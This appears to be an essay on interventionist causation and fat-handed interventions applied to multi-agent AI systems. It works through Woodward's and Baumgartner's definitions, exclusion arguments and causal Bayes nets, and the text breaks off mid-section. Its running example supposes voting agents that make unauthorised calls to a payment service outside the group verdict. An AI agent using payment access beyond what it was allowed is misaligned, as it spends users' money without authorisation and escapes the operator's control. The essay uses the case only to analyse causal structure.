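# Group-level interventions on multi-agent AI systems and the fat-handedness problem

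## The question, the concepts and a small example

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents work on one task. Most agents are now large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text. Each agent has standing instructions and a few tools, such as a web browser or an account for sending messages and payments. Some designers give the agents separate roles, such as planner and checker, while others run several copies of one model and let the copies vote. Either way, the system produces a verdict or a plan that belongs to no single agent.

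The operator of a multi-agent system rarely deals with the agents one at a time. It is easier to rewrite the system prompt (the identical standing instructions that every agent receives), edit a memory that all of them read, or change the rule that combines their votes into one result. Suppose an operator makes one of these changes, and the system begins to approve a kind of request it used to turn down. The operator may have changed the outlook of every agent as well as the group's attitude, and each agent has its own tools. Did the operator intervene on one attitude of the group, or on many states of its members at once?

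The answer determines what an experiment on the system can show. A check on verdicts would catch the edit's effects if they all came through the group's verdict, but it will miss some of them if the edit also worked through the agents separately. Philosophers and statisticians call a manipulation fat-handed when it changes its target and also changes, by another route, something else that affects the outcome. The idea comes from work on experiments such as drug trials, and philosophers later extended it to organisms and their parts. Applying it to a committee of language models takes some care.

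### Group attitudes and their base

Statements about a group are often shorthand for statements about its members. "The jury was tired" means that each juror was tired. But in *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, governments, churches and other organised bodies can be agents in their own right. On their account, an agent needs some method for turning its picture of the world and its goals into action, and an organisation can have one. A company can then believe that a merger will succeed even if few of its employees believe this or have any view on the matter. A group attitude in this sense is a belief, goal or judgement that one attributes to the system as a whole, and most members need not share it.

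A handful of language models and a vote counter may not be organised enough to count as an agent. A system that votes once and shuts down has few, if any, lasting goals. But we can ask the causal question without settling this, because it arises whenever a system acts as a whole on a verdict.

According to the review of *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, List and Pettit accept methodological individualism, which here means that some mathematical function of the members' attitudes must determine the group's attitudes. They settle on a holistic function, which takes each member's whole set of attitudes across many propositions and returns the group's whole set. The group's view on one proposition therefore need not follow from the members' views on that proposition. List and Pettit draw this complication from the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions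 contradict one another. It does not arise when a group takes a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question.

The relation between the two levels is supervenience. One kind of state supervenes on another, its base, when it cannot change unless the base changes. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, apply the relation to whole mechanisms and their working parts, and they stress that it runs one way only, since the parts may change while the behaviour of the whole stays the same. For example, if five agents vote and three yes votes are enough to pass a motion, a fourth yes changes the base but not the verdict. Of the 32 possible patterns of five votes, 16 produce a yes verdict.

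Philosophers define supervenience in several ways. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, finds that all the definitions share two features: a change in the higher-level state always comes with a change in the base, and the relation between the two is not causal.

The second feature concerns the verdict itself, which here means what the votes come to under the rule. A motion that wins a majority has it by the time the last vote is cast. An engineer might object that in a real system a program counts the votes and stores the result a moment later, which looks like ordinary causation. The votes do cause the stored result, but the stored result is only a record of the verdict. If somebody overwrites that record with a yes that the votes do not support, the executor (the program that carries verdicts out) will act on it. Most people would say that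 this person forged the group's verdict and left the verdict itself unchanged.

What one can say about a given system also depends on what the base includes and whether supervenience is strict. With the rule fixed, the votes determine the verdict. But if an operator lowers the threshold from three votes to two, the verdict can change while every vote stays the same, so the verdict strictly supervenes on the base only if the base includes the rule. Some designers have another language model read the votes and write the verdict, and that model may give different verdicts on the same votes in two runs. The votes then fix only the probability of each verdict. Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, defends a probabilistic relation of this general kind between brain and mind. Supervenience is strict with a plain vote count, which is the easier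 case to think about.

### What counts as an intervention

Asking what an operator intervened on requires a standard for interventions. The most widely used one in philosophy comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). It starts from the common idea that if *X* causes *Y*, then changing *X* in the right way should change *Y*, and the difficulty is in specifying the right way.

Woodward's first definition, (M), says when *X* causes *Y*. It is relative to a set of variables **V**, the variables that somebody has chosen to put in the model. As Baumgartner and Gebharter quote it, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* relative to **V** if and only if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y*, or the probability distribution of *Y*, while one holds every other variable in **V** fixed at some value. Write **Z** for those other variables. Then there must be values *x*, *x′* and **z** for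 which

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*), do(**Z** = **z**)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x′*), do(**Z** = **z**)).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure both lowers the needle and causes the storm. A low reading is therefore evidence that a storm is coming, and P(storm | low reading) is higher than the usual rate of storms. But someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) equals the usual rate.

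(M) also covers causes that work through intermediate steps. *X* is a contributing cause of *Y* relative to **V** if a chain of direct causes leads from *X* to *Y*, and some intervention on *X* changes *Y* when we hold fixed every variable in **V** that is not on the chain.

The second definition, (IV), says what an intervention is. A variable *I* is an intervention variable for *X* with respect to *Y* if and only if it meets four conditions:

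- (i) *I* causes *X* (*I* → *X*).
- (ii) *I* acts as a switch for the other causes of *X*: when *I* takes certain values, *X* depends on *I* alone.
- (iii) Every directed path from *I* to *Y* goes through *X* (*I* → … → *X* → … → *Y*, and no way round).
- (iv) *I* is statistically independent of every variable *Z* that causes *Y* along a path that misses *X* (*I* ⫫ *Z*).

An intervention on *X* is then the event of *I* taking some value that causes *X* to take a particular value.

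A drug trial can fail each of these conditions. Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005) describes a trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy, for depression, in which a fair coin flip decides whether each patient gets the herb or a dummy pill. *I* is the coin flip, *X* is whether the patient takes the herb, and *Y* is recovery. Suppose the patients throw away whatever they receive. The coin then has no influence on what they take, and condition (i) fails. Or suppose patients who like alternative medicine buy the herb at a pharmacy regardless of the coin flip. The coin still affects who takes the herb, but so do the patients' own preferences, so it does not act as the switch that condition (ii) requires.

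Condition (iii) fails when treatment has a placebo effect. Patients who know they are getting a remedy expect to improve, and that expectation helps them improve even if the herb is useless. The coin flip then affects recovery through expectation, on a path that bypasses the herb. Condition (iv) fails when the doctors stop using the coin flip and give the herb to the patients who look sturdier. Sturdiness helps recovery independently of the herb and is now correlated with who gets it, so some of the recovery caused by sturdiness is wrongly attributed to the herb.

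Breaking some of these conditions does less harm than breaking others. Scheines points out that an experimenter can sometimes do without full control of *X*. If all the dependencies are linear, dividing the correlation between *I* and *Y* by the correlation between *I* and *X* gives an estimate of the strength of *X*'s effect on *Y*, even when a hidden common cause affects both. No such remedy exists when *I* acts on *Y* directly. The tolerance for partial control is somewhat reassuring for anyone who studies language models, since a new system prompt seldom dictates an agent's vote. It makes one vote more likely, but the vote still depends on the case at hand.

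According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defining causes by interventions and interventions by causes is not harmfully circular. To check whether *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*, we need to know about the links from *I* to *X*, other routes to *Y* and what else influences *I*. This does not require already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*, which is the question being tested.

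The definition also does not require a human agent. A coin flip can be an intervention, and so can a software fault that happens to set one variable and disturbs nothing else. A free and deliberate human act, however, may fail to be one. If an operator rewrites a prompt solely to change the group's verdict, that purpose does not make the rewrite an intervention on the verdict. Whether it is one depends only on the causal paths that lead from the rewrite.

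Unlike (M), (IV) is not relative to a set of variables. Baumgartner insists on this difference because, if we could judge interventions by the modelled variables alone, we could no longer distinguish a real causal link from the effect of a common cause that the model leaves out. So a diagram that shows only "prompt", "verdict" and "outcome" does not make a prompt edit an intervention on the verdict, since the edit may still reach the outcome through the agents' own tool use, a path the diagram omits.

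### Two ways of having a fat hand

Scheines credits the term "fat-hand" to Kevin Kelly and illustrates it with a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others. He defines a fat-hand intervention *I* on *X* as a direct cause of *X* and also of *Y*, or of some other cause of *Y*. Baumgartner and Gebharter cite his paper for the term but define it as an intervention that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. Taken literally, their definition would include the harmless case in which *I* acts on *X* alone and *X* then acts on *Y* in two ways. Scheines's definition excludes this case because it requires at least one path to bypass *X*.

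He distinguishes fat-handedness from what he calls treatment bias, where something else influences the intervention itself. The doctors who favour sturdy patients are an example. An operator who tightens the system prompt whenever risky requests come in would be another, since the requests also affect the outcome independently of the prompt.

Scheines distinguishes two forms of fat-hand intervention. In one, *I* acts on *Y* directly, which he calls fatal to causal inference. In the other, *I* acts on another variable *Z*, which acts on *Y*. If the experimenters have measured *Z*, they can compare cases with the same *Z* and see whether *X* still makes a difference. They can also redesign the trial so that both groups get pills that look alike. Both groups will then have the same expectations, so any remaining difference in recovery must come from the herb. A side path is a route from the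 manipulation to the effect that does not go through the target. Side paths are common and sometimes hard to find, but the nature of the target does not make them inevitable.

Supervenience causes another kind of fat-handedness. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding supervenes on events in certain cells: potassium ions leave, pressure falls and tissue collapses. A touch that makes the leaves fold must also change the cells, because folding without a change in the cells is impossible. No redesign, such as a finer instrument, can avoid this. Scheines's remedy of comparing cases in which the further variable is the same also fails. Here that variable is the state of the cells, and plants whose cells are all in the same state have leaves that are all in the same state, so there is no variation to study.

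When the counting rule is fixed, nobody can change the verdict without also changing its base, the individual votes. An experimenter can hardly be faulted for changing both.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that if every cause of the folding that researchers find also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the cells make up the folding. If the two merely shared a common cause, it would be a mystery why nobody ever finds a way to affect the leaves alone. Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts are linked without saying that one causes the other, and Krickel discusses both proposals as "fat-handedness approaches". In this literature, a term for a flaw in experiments thus came to describe a sign that one thing constitutes another. Readers who move between the two literatures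 may need to check which sense an author means.

Woodward's 2003 definition does not distinguish a side path from a change in the base of *X*. Condition (iii) requires every path from *I* to *Y* to go through *X*, and a path through the base violates it just as a placebo effect does. Baumgartner uses this in the exclusion argument to conclude that higher-level states cause nothing. Woodward (2011) responds in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* with a relaxed definition that lets the base change along with the target. An operator who is told that an edit was fat-handed can do little with that information without knowing whether the extra change was a side path, which somebody could have closed, or only the change in the base that accompanies every change of verdict.

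### Five agents and a vote

A small artificial system lets us quantify these distinctions. Five agents read a request and vote independently on whether to release a payment. Each votes yes with probability 0.4. If at least three vote yes, the group's verdict is yes, and an executor program releases the payment. The executor's only input is the verdict.

The agents can also call the payment service directly. Each agent that votes yes makes a stray, unauthorised call with probability 0.1, whatever the verdict. Agents that vote no make no stray calls.

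Let *N* be the number of yes votes, *G* the group's verdict and *C* the number of stray calls. A particular pattern with *k* yes votes has probability 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(5−*k*), and the number of such patterns is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of five. Multiplying the two gives the probability of *k* yes votes:

| Yes votes (*N*) | Patterns | Probability | Verdict (*G*) | Expected stray calls |
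|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0778 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2592 | no | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.3456 | no | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2304 | yes | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0768 | yes | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0102 | yes | 0.5 |

The last three rows add up to the probability of a yes verdict:

P(*G* = yes) = 0.2304 + 0.0768 + 0.0102 ≈ 0.317.

Each of the five agents votes yes with probability 0.4, and an agent that votes yes then strays with probability 0.1. The expected number of stray calls per request is therefore E(*C*) = 5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, or an average of one every five requests. The probability of at least one stray call on a request is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 0.185.

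Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, since copies of one model that read the same request tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always vote alike, the probability of a yes verdict rises from 0.317 to 0.4, because the verdict is then the same as any single agent's vote. The expected number of stray calls stays at 0.2 because it depends only on how often each agent votes yes. The same change in the agents can therefore affect the verdict and the stray calls differently, so the two are worth recording separately.

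Each vote counts towards the verdict and so belongs to the verdict's base. A vote also sometimes causes its agent to call the payment service directly, whatever the verdict. A manipulation that raises the number of yes votes therefore affects the payment service both through the executor and through these direct calls. An engineer can stop the direct calls without changing the votes or the verdict by removing the agents' own access to the service, but no comparable measure would make the verdict independent of the votes.

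By construction, the verdict in this system does not cause stray calls. Yes votes produce the stray calls and also make up the verdict. Requests that end in a yes verdict average about 3.31 yes votes and therefore 0.331 stray calls, while those that end in a no average about 1.39 and 0.139. Stray calls are thus more than twice as frequent after a yes, and somebody who had only the logs could easily conclude that a yes verdict encourages the agents to stray.

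Under a fixed rule, the five votes determine the verdict, so we cannot change the verdict while holding the votes fixed. This rules out the obvious way to correct the analyst, which is to follow (M) and check whether the stray calls change when the verdict changes and the votes do not. That does no harm here, because the verdict has no influence on the stray calls. But the same test is also impossible for the executor, which releases the payment solely because the verdict is yes.

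## Whether a group attitude can be intervened on at all

The five agents' verdict causes the executor's payment if any group's verdict ever causes anything. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, however, the verdict does not cause the payment, and nothing an operator could do to the system would count as an intervention on the verdict.

The argument for this comes from Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (2009). Baumgartner was arguing against philosophers who hold that mental states supervene on brain states, differ from them, and can still make our limbs move. But his argument applies to any state that supervenes on the causes of some effect, including the verdict, which supervenes on votes that cause a payment.

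### The exclusion argument

Keep the majority rule fixed. Let *G* be the verdict, as before, and write *B* for the five individual votes (the base) and *R* for the executor's release of the payment. With these in place of Baumgartner's mental and physical variables, the argument has three premises, from which the rest follows:

1. Premise: (M) is the right account of causation. So *G* causes *R* only if an intervention on *G* with respect to *R* is possible and would change *R*.
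2. Premise: *G* supervenes on *B* and is not identical to it. So *G* never changes unless *B* changes, and neither causes the other.
3. Premise: *B* causes *R*.
4. By lines 2 and 3, a causal path leads from *B* to *R* without passing through *G*.
5. By condition (iv) of (IV), an intervention variable for *G* with respect to *R* must be statistically independent of any cause of *R* on such a path. It must therefore be independent of *B*.
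6. By line 2, whatever changes *G* also changes *B*. So nothing can meet the requirement in line 5, and no intervention on *G* with respect to *R* is possible.
7. By line 1, *G* does not cause *R*.

The executor reads the stored result and never the votes, so an engineer will probably object to line 4. But the stored result is only a record of the verdict, so the chain from the votes through that record to the payment does not pass through the verdict itself. Overwriting the record would meet the strict definition of an intervention on the record, but not on the verdict.

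Leaving the votes out of the model does not help, because (IV) does not depend on which variables the model includes. Baumgartner therefore concludes in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* (2010) that the higher-level state does not cause the effect relative to any set of variables.

The verdict also fails (M) in another way, because (M) requires changing the verdict while holding the votes fixed, which is impossible. Baumgartner's 2009 paper considers three readings of (M), and the exclusion argument succeeds on two of them. On the third and laxest, the impossible test does no harm, because *X* causes *Y* whenever nobody could intervene on *X* with respect to *Y*. But the first human step on the Moon was Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module, and nobody can intervene on an event with respect to itself, so this reading implies that the step caused itself.

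The argument does not rule out a group verdict's effect on a later group verdict. Suppose the five agents vote again the next day and yesterday's verdict sways them. Yesterday's votes may cause today's votes, but today's votes make up today's verdict and do not cause it. If yesterday's votes therefore do not count as a cause of today's verdict, an intervention on yesterday's verdict is allowed to change them too. Baumgartner makes the corresponding point about mental states in a footnote. This exception helps an operator little, because operators mostly worry about payments and messages.

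### How it differs from Kim's argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is older and better known. Kim assumes that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, that mental states supervene on physical states without being identical to them, and that effects do not routinely have two sufficient causes at once. On these assumptions, if a brain state is enough to make an arm move, the decision to move the arm does not also cause the movement. Someone who believes in mental causation can reject the first assumption or accept that many effects have two sufficient causes.

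Neither move works against Baumgartner, who assumes only that the base makes some difference to the effect. He also shows that (M) allows an effect to have two sufficient causes at once. In his example, one neuron makes two others fire, and either of these is enough to set off a fourth. An experimenter can silence one of the middle neurons and switch the other on and off, and this switches the fourth on and off too. Both middle neurons therefore count as causes, although each is normally redundant. The verdict does not count as a cause under (M), because nobody can switch it on and off while holding the votes fixed.

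The weaker premises make the argument easier to apply to AI systems, where votes seldom guarantee an outcome. Five yes votes may lead to no payment because the executor crashes or the payment service rejects the request. The votes are then not a sufficient cause of payment, but they still make a difference to whether it happens, which is all Baumgartner's argument needs. Stern and Eva (2020) point out in *Antireductionist Interventionism* that Kim denied that his argument deprives a whole object of causal powers beyond those of its parts. Baumgartner's conclusion, however, covers any higher-level property whose base has effects.

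Baumgartner himself rejects the conclusion. His 2010 paper holds that science has to settle whether higher-level states have lower-level effects. Since he takes the argument to be valid, he infers that one of its premises must be false. Few people would give up premise 3. One could give up premise 2 and reduce the verdict to the votes. Saying only that the votes constitute the verdict, as *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* might suggest, would not mean giving up premise 2. Woodward gave up premise 1 in its original form.

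### Woodward's relaxed definition

Woodward's first answer, in a 2008 paper that Baumgartner discusses, was that a causal claim has no clear sense if the interventions it calls for are logically or conceptually impossible. "The verdict caused the payment" would then be neither true nor false. This stops the exclusion argument, but people who say that a board's decision ruined a company think they are saying something true.

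In 2011 Woodward argued instead that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Baumgartner sets out the resulting definitions in his 2013 paper. The new definition of an intervention variable, (IV\*), keeps conditions (i) and (ii) of (IV) and replaces the other two with these:

- (iii\*) Every directed path from *I* to *Y* goes through *X*, or through a variable *Z* that has a supervenience or definitional relation to *X*.
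- (iv\*) *I* is statistically independent of every cause of *Y*, except for causes on a path through *X* or through such a *Z*.

Under (M\*), *X* is a direct cause of *Y* relative to **V** if and only if some possible (IV\*) intervention on *X* changes *Y*, or its probability distribution, while one holds fixed all other variables in **V** except those related to *X* or *Y* by supervenience or definition. *X* is a contributing cause of *Y* if a chain of direct causes leads from *X* to *Y* and some possible (IV\*) intervention on *X* changes *Y* when certain variables are held fixed. For this second test, one holds fixed all variables except those on a causal path from *X* to *Y* and those on a path to *Y* from something related to *X* or *Y* by supervenience or definition.

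The wording of (M\*) is Baumgartner's reconstruction, because Woodward described the change to (M) without writing out a new definition. In the 2010 paper, the label (M\*) refers to a different proposal, which does not apply where interventions are impossible. That paper also contains an earlier relaxed definition, but it changes only condition (iv), which does not seem to be enough because a path through the votes still violates the old condition (iii).

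Suppose a tester sets all five votes, first with two agents voting yes and then with three. The verdict changes from no to yes, and the executor releases the payment. Under (IV) the tester has not intervened on the verdict, because the votes changed too. Under (IV\*) the tester has, and by (M\*) the verdict causes the payment.

Woodward justifies the change by arguing that we hold other variables fixed so that they don't mislead us, and that the base of *X* cannot mislead us about *X*. Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* criticises this reply and quotes a 2015 paper in which Woodward calls it "inappropriate to control for supervenience bases" when testing what supervenes on them. Woodward keeps this view in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), where he argues that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously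 changes its lower-level realizer to match, and that the realizer is not a confounder.

### Total cholesterol as a test case

Woodward supports his reason with an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol helps prevent it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two. It would be absurd to test how total cholesterol affects the heart by trying to change the total while holding both components fixed, since arithmetic rules this out. Woodward also appeals to drug trials. Nobody tests whether a drug cures a disease by changing the drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and nobody concludes from the lack of such a test that the drug does nothing.

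The cholesterol example shows that holding the base fixed can be the wrong test, but it also exposes a difficulty that the relaxed definition does not remove. Stern and Eva compare a person who has 80 units of high-density and 120 of low-density cholesterol with a person who has 120 of high-density and 80 of low-density. Both have a total of 200, but the first has a much higher risk of heart disease. Raising somebody's total by 20 could therefore help or harm them, depending on which component increases. Whether setting a higher-level variable has one definite effect is a further question, to which Christian List and Peter Menzies gave an influential answer. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a treatment that differs from theirs in some respects.

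Baumgartner (2013) objects that the cholesterol case is too easy. Total cholesterol is nothing over and above its components, so it affects the heart only through them. There is only one causal process, which we can describe coarsely or finely. He says the same about the drug and its chemistry, and about a pigeon that pecks at anything red and hence at anything scarlet, an example others had used to support Woodward's view. His opponents hold that a mental state is something beyond its physical basis, and some of them give it causal powers of its own. If two things each have their own power over an effect and always change together, we would normally call the experiment confounded. Baumgartner sees no reason to make an exception when one of them supervenes on the other.

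Whether Woodward's reason survives Baumgartner's objection therefore depends on which of these cases a group attitude resembles. It survives for a plain vote count, because a majority verdict resembles total cholesterol: given the rule, anyone can write down the function from votes to verdict. It is less secure for other attitudes. Observers might ascribe a standing goal to a system from its behavior over several weeks, without being able to say which combinations of member states would amount to that goal. If they also claim that the goal has an effect that the members' states do not have, they need to argue that those states are not confounding the test.

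### An exemption that is too wide

Taken literally, (IV\*) allows too much. When the tester goes from two yes votes to three, the expected number of stray calls rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The tester's action affects the stray calls through the votes, which are the verdict's base, so (iii\*) and (iv\*) both allow this path. By (M\*), the verdict is then a cause of the stray calls, even though we built the system so that it isn't. Going from three yes votes to four adds another 0.1 without changing the verdict.

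Baumgartner points out that, under the relaxed definitions, a higher-level state counts as a cause of an effect of its base whenever an intervention on that state goes along with a change in the effect. He writes that he cannot see even the beginning of an argument for ruling out cases in which the base alone causes the effect. The stray calls look like such a case.

A defender of the relaxed definition might reply that a yes verdict just is three or more yes votes, and that three or more yes votes do bring more stray calls than two or fewer. This is correct, and it makes the verdict a rough summary of what causes the stray calls. But that summary would mislead an operator who wanted to prevent them. Raising the threshold from three votes to four would make yes verdicts much rarer but leave stray calls as frequent as before, provided the agents kept voting the same way.

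The exemption should therefore cover only the effects votes have by being counted. A vote contributes to the executor's payment because a program counts it, but it leads to a stray call through the agent that cast it, without being counted. So for judging a change, the stray calls lie on a side path, because the route to them runs neither through the verdict nor through the votes in their role as the verdict's base. This exemption is narrower than the text of (IV\*), and anyone using the relaxed definition to judge a real system needs the narrower version.

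### Active or idle

Baumgartner has another objection, which narrowing the exemption does not answer. Consider two accounts of the executor's payment. In the first, the verdict and the votes both cause the stored result that the executor reads. In the second, only the votes cause it. The accounts would make different predictions only if somebody changed the verdict while holding the votes fixed. Supervenience makes that impossible, so no experiment can distinguish them. Baumgartner argued more generally in 2010 that for any structure with a higher-level cause, there is another that fits all possible data equally well but in which the higher-level state causes nothing. Yet under the relaxed definition, the higher-level state always counts as a cause, and no evidence can justify choosing that structure over the other.

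The 2013 paper adds that even an active higher-level state would contribute little on its own. If we hold the stored result fixed, changing the verdict doesn't change the payment. So any separate contribution from the verdict ends at the stored result. From there a single chain of events leads to the payment, and we can credit it to either the votes or the verdict.

Unlike a neuroscientist, an operator can change the counting rule without changing any votes, and this may change the payment. But such a change does not show that the verdict causes anything, since Baumgartner could include the rule in the base and say that the enlarged base does all the causing.

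According to Baumgartner, Woodward replies that the question of which account is true is ill-posed. Interventionists hold that there is no causal difference without a difference in what one could manipulate. The two accounts imply the same results for every possible manipulation, so they describe the same causal structure, and the only choice is how to draw it. Baumgartner answers that this makes the arrow from the higher-level state a matter of convention. One could equally adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would leave that arrow out. Neither convention would provide experimental proof that minds affect bodies.

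Baetu has a different objection to Woodward's reply. He thinks that declaring some variables harmless in advance undermines experimental tests, whose purpose is to rule out rival explanations. He recommends the parallel designs common in medicine, which compare two groups that are alike except for the treatment, so that nobody needs to hold the background fixed or even know what is in it. An operator could do this by randomly assigning each request to one of two copies of the system, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The comparison would show whether the new prompt affects payments, but not whether it does so through the verdict or through the separate agents. Baetu accepts that experimental design does not remove this kind of uncertainty. Removing it requires more information about what the variables physically are.

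This information is often available for a multi-agent system. An engineer can read the executor's code, see that it takes only the stored result as input, and check which agents have access to the payment service. The engineer can't determine from this whether the verdict is active or idle, but no decision about the prompt, the memory or the rule depends on the answer, because every edit would have the same consequences under both accounts. The objection is more serious for someone who claims to have shown experimentally that an AI collective has causal powers beyond those of its members, because an experiment that satisfies only the relaxed definition cannot support that claim.

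### The dispute in causal Bayes nets

Statisticians and computer scientists often represent causes in a causal Bayes net, a diagram of arrows between variables together with a probability distribution over them. Two rules connect the arrows to the probabilities. The causal Markov condition requires each variable, given its direct causes, to be independent of every other variable that is not one of its effects. The minimality condition requires that deleting any arrow would break the Markov condition.

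Alexander Gebharter used these rules in 2017 for a new version of the exclusion argument, which Stern and Eva reconstruct. He lets an arrow stand for either causation or supervenience. For the five agents, we draw one arrow from the votes to the verdict, for supervenience, and one from the votes to the payment, for causation. Once we know the votes, we know the verdict for certain, so learning the verdict tells us nothing more about the payment:

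P(*R* | *B*, *G*) = P(*R* | *B*).

Minimality rules out an arrow from the verdict to the payment because the arrow would be superfluous, so according to this argument the verdict causes nothing. Stern and Eva point out that the argument does not require physical causes to be sufficient for their effects, although Gebharter's 2017 version assumed they are.

Excluding the verdict depends largely on having drawn the arrow from the votes to the payment first. Once we know the verdict, knowing the votes doesn't help us predict the payment either, because the executor responds only to the verdict. So we could replace the direct arrow with one from the votes to the verdict and another from the verdict to the payment. This diagram has just as many arrows and satisfies both rules. A supporter of exclusion can insist on the direct arrow by arguing that the votes cause the payment but not the verdict.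 But that relies on premises 2 and 3 of the original argument to exclude the verdict, since the probabilities don't settle the matter. The alternative diagram does fail for the stray calls, because they still depend on the number of yes votes when we know the verdict.

Stern and Eva reply to Gebharter that a missing arrow in one acceptable diagram does not prove that there is no causation. They use a well-known example in which the contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Suppose the two effects cancel out exactly. A diagram with only the pill and thrombosis will then have no arrow, although the pill affects thrombosis in two ways. For *X* to cause *Y*, they therefore require only that *X* have a path to *Y* in an acceptable diagram over some suitable set of variables. If we leave out the votes, the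 verdict and the payment are correlated, so the Markov condition requires an arrow between them.

Whether we may leave out the votes depends on which variables a suitable set must include. The usual requirement, causal sufficiency, is that the set include every common cause of two of its members. We may then omit the votes, because they cause the payment but not the verdict. Supporters of exclusion can demand that the set also include anything that is a cause or a base of one variable and a cause or a base of another, a requirement Stern and Eva call e-parent sufficiency. The votes must then be included, because they are a base of the verdict and a cause of the payment, and the verdict is again causally idle.

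They also describe an intermediate requirement, difference-maker sufficiency, under which we may omit such a common base if one of the two variables screens it off from the rest. Total cholesterol does not screen off its components from heart disease, because the components tell us more about the risk than the total does, so the components have to go in. In the five-agent system, the verdict screens off the votes from the payment: the executor pays after three yes votes and after five alike. It does not screen them off from the stray calls, since three yes votes lead us to expect 0.3 stray calls and five lead us to expect 0.5. If we assume that an arrow in a suitable diagram does indicate a cause, the three requirements give these results:

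| Requirement on the variables | Verdict causes payment | Verdict causes stray calls |
|---|---|---|
| Causal sufficiency | yes | yes |
| E-parent sufficiency | no | no |
| Difference-maker sufficiency | yes | no |

Only difference-maker sufficiency agrees with how we built the system. It also gives a practical test for the narrower exemption. If the votes still help predict an effect once we know the verdict, they probably influence that effect in some way other than by being counted.

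Stern and Eva do not insist on this requirement, and they concede that higher-level variables rarely screen off their bases completely. Economists say that productivity drives growth, for example, but we can very likely learn more about growth from hours worked and the value of output than from productivity. The requirement would therefore not count productivity as a cause of growth. Their main claim is only that one can consistently use Bayes nets, accept supervenience and believe in higher-level causes, provided one does not demand e-parent sufficiency. Software is a favourable case for the stricter test because a designer can give the executor only the verdict. If the executor also received the margin of the vote, and treated a narrow yes with more caution, the screening off would fail for the payment too.

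Others think the problem lies in supervenience itself. In *Interventionism and Supervenience* (2014), Eronen and Brooks argue that using supervenience within the interventionist framework is deeply problematic, though they do not abandon an interventionist answer to the exclusion problem. For a voting system, we can often do without supervenience, since the counting rule specifies exactly how the verdict depends on the votes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) keep supervenience but let the base determine only the probabilities of the higher-level state.

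That looser relation suits a system in which a language model reads the votes and writes the verdict. Line 6 of the exclusion argument then fails, because the verdict can change while the votes stay the same. But this may not be supervenience of any kind. The model reads the votes and then writes a text, which looks like ordinary causation, and an operator could change that text without changing any vote. If the text is the group's verdict rather than just a record of it, such a change could satisfy even the strict definition.

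### The choice between the definitions

If the votes and the rule together determine the verdict, no change counts as an intervention on the verdict under the strict definition. An operator can edit the prompt, the memory or the rule, but any edit that changes the verdict also changes the votes or the rule. This answer is simple, but anyone who accepts it must also accept it for the individual agents. An agent's vote presumably supervenes on computations inside the model that runs the agent, and those computations have effects of their own. By the same seven-line argument, the vote then causes nothing. So the strict definition gives no reason to prefer explanations in terms of individual agents, and it does not distinguish careful edits from clumsy ones, since neither counts as an intervention.

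Under the relaxed definition, a change counts as an intervention on the group attitude with respect to some effect if it changes the attitude and has no side path to that effect. Anyone who adopts this definition must specify the base, because otherwise nobody can tell a side path from the change in the base that accompanies every change of verdict. They also cannot show by experiment that the attitude does something its base does not. Finally, they must judge a change separately for each effect. For example, a tester who sets the five votes intervenes on the verdict with respect to the executor's payment, but not with respect to the total amount that leaves the account, as long as the agents can call the payment service themselves.

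## Deciding which parts of the system make up the group attitude

To use the relaxed definition, we have to know what the base of a group attitude contains. In the five-agent system, the base could be the votes alone or the votes and the counting rule. Other systems also have shared memory and channels for messages between agents, and either might belong to the base. What belongs to the base depends partly on what sort of thing a group attitude is, which philosophers of group agency dispute.

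### An inner state or a pattern in behaviour

Functionalists, among them Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein, hold that an attitude is an internal state with the right causes and effects. A person's belief that it is raining, for example, is the state that signs of rain produce and that, together with a wish to stay dry, makes the person take an umbrella. This definition doesn't require a brain, so a group can have such a state too. In the five-agent system, three or more yes votes under a threshold of three could count as a decision to pay, because they arise in response to a request and lead the executor to release the money. An operator can change this state on a single request by changing votes. The threshold also matters, because three yes votes under a threshold of four would not lead to payment and so would not be a decision to pay.

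Interpretivists such as Deborah Tollefsen look only at what the group does. They hold that a group has an attitude if an ideally well-informed observer could predict its behaviour by ascribing that attitude to it. List and Pettit also take this approach, although they describe it as a kind of functionalism. The attitude is then a disposition of the whole system, and no particular internal state has to correspond to it. For example, if a system pays most refunds readily but refuses large ones to new customers, an observer might say that it distrusts new customers.

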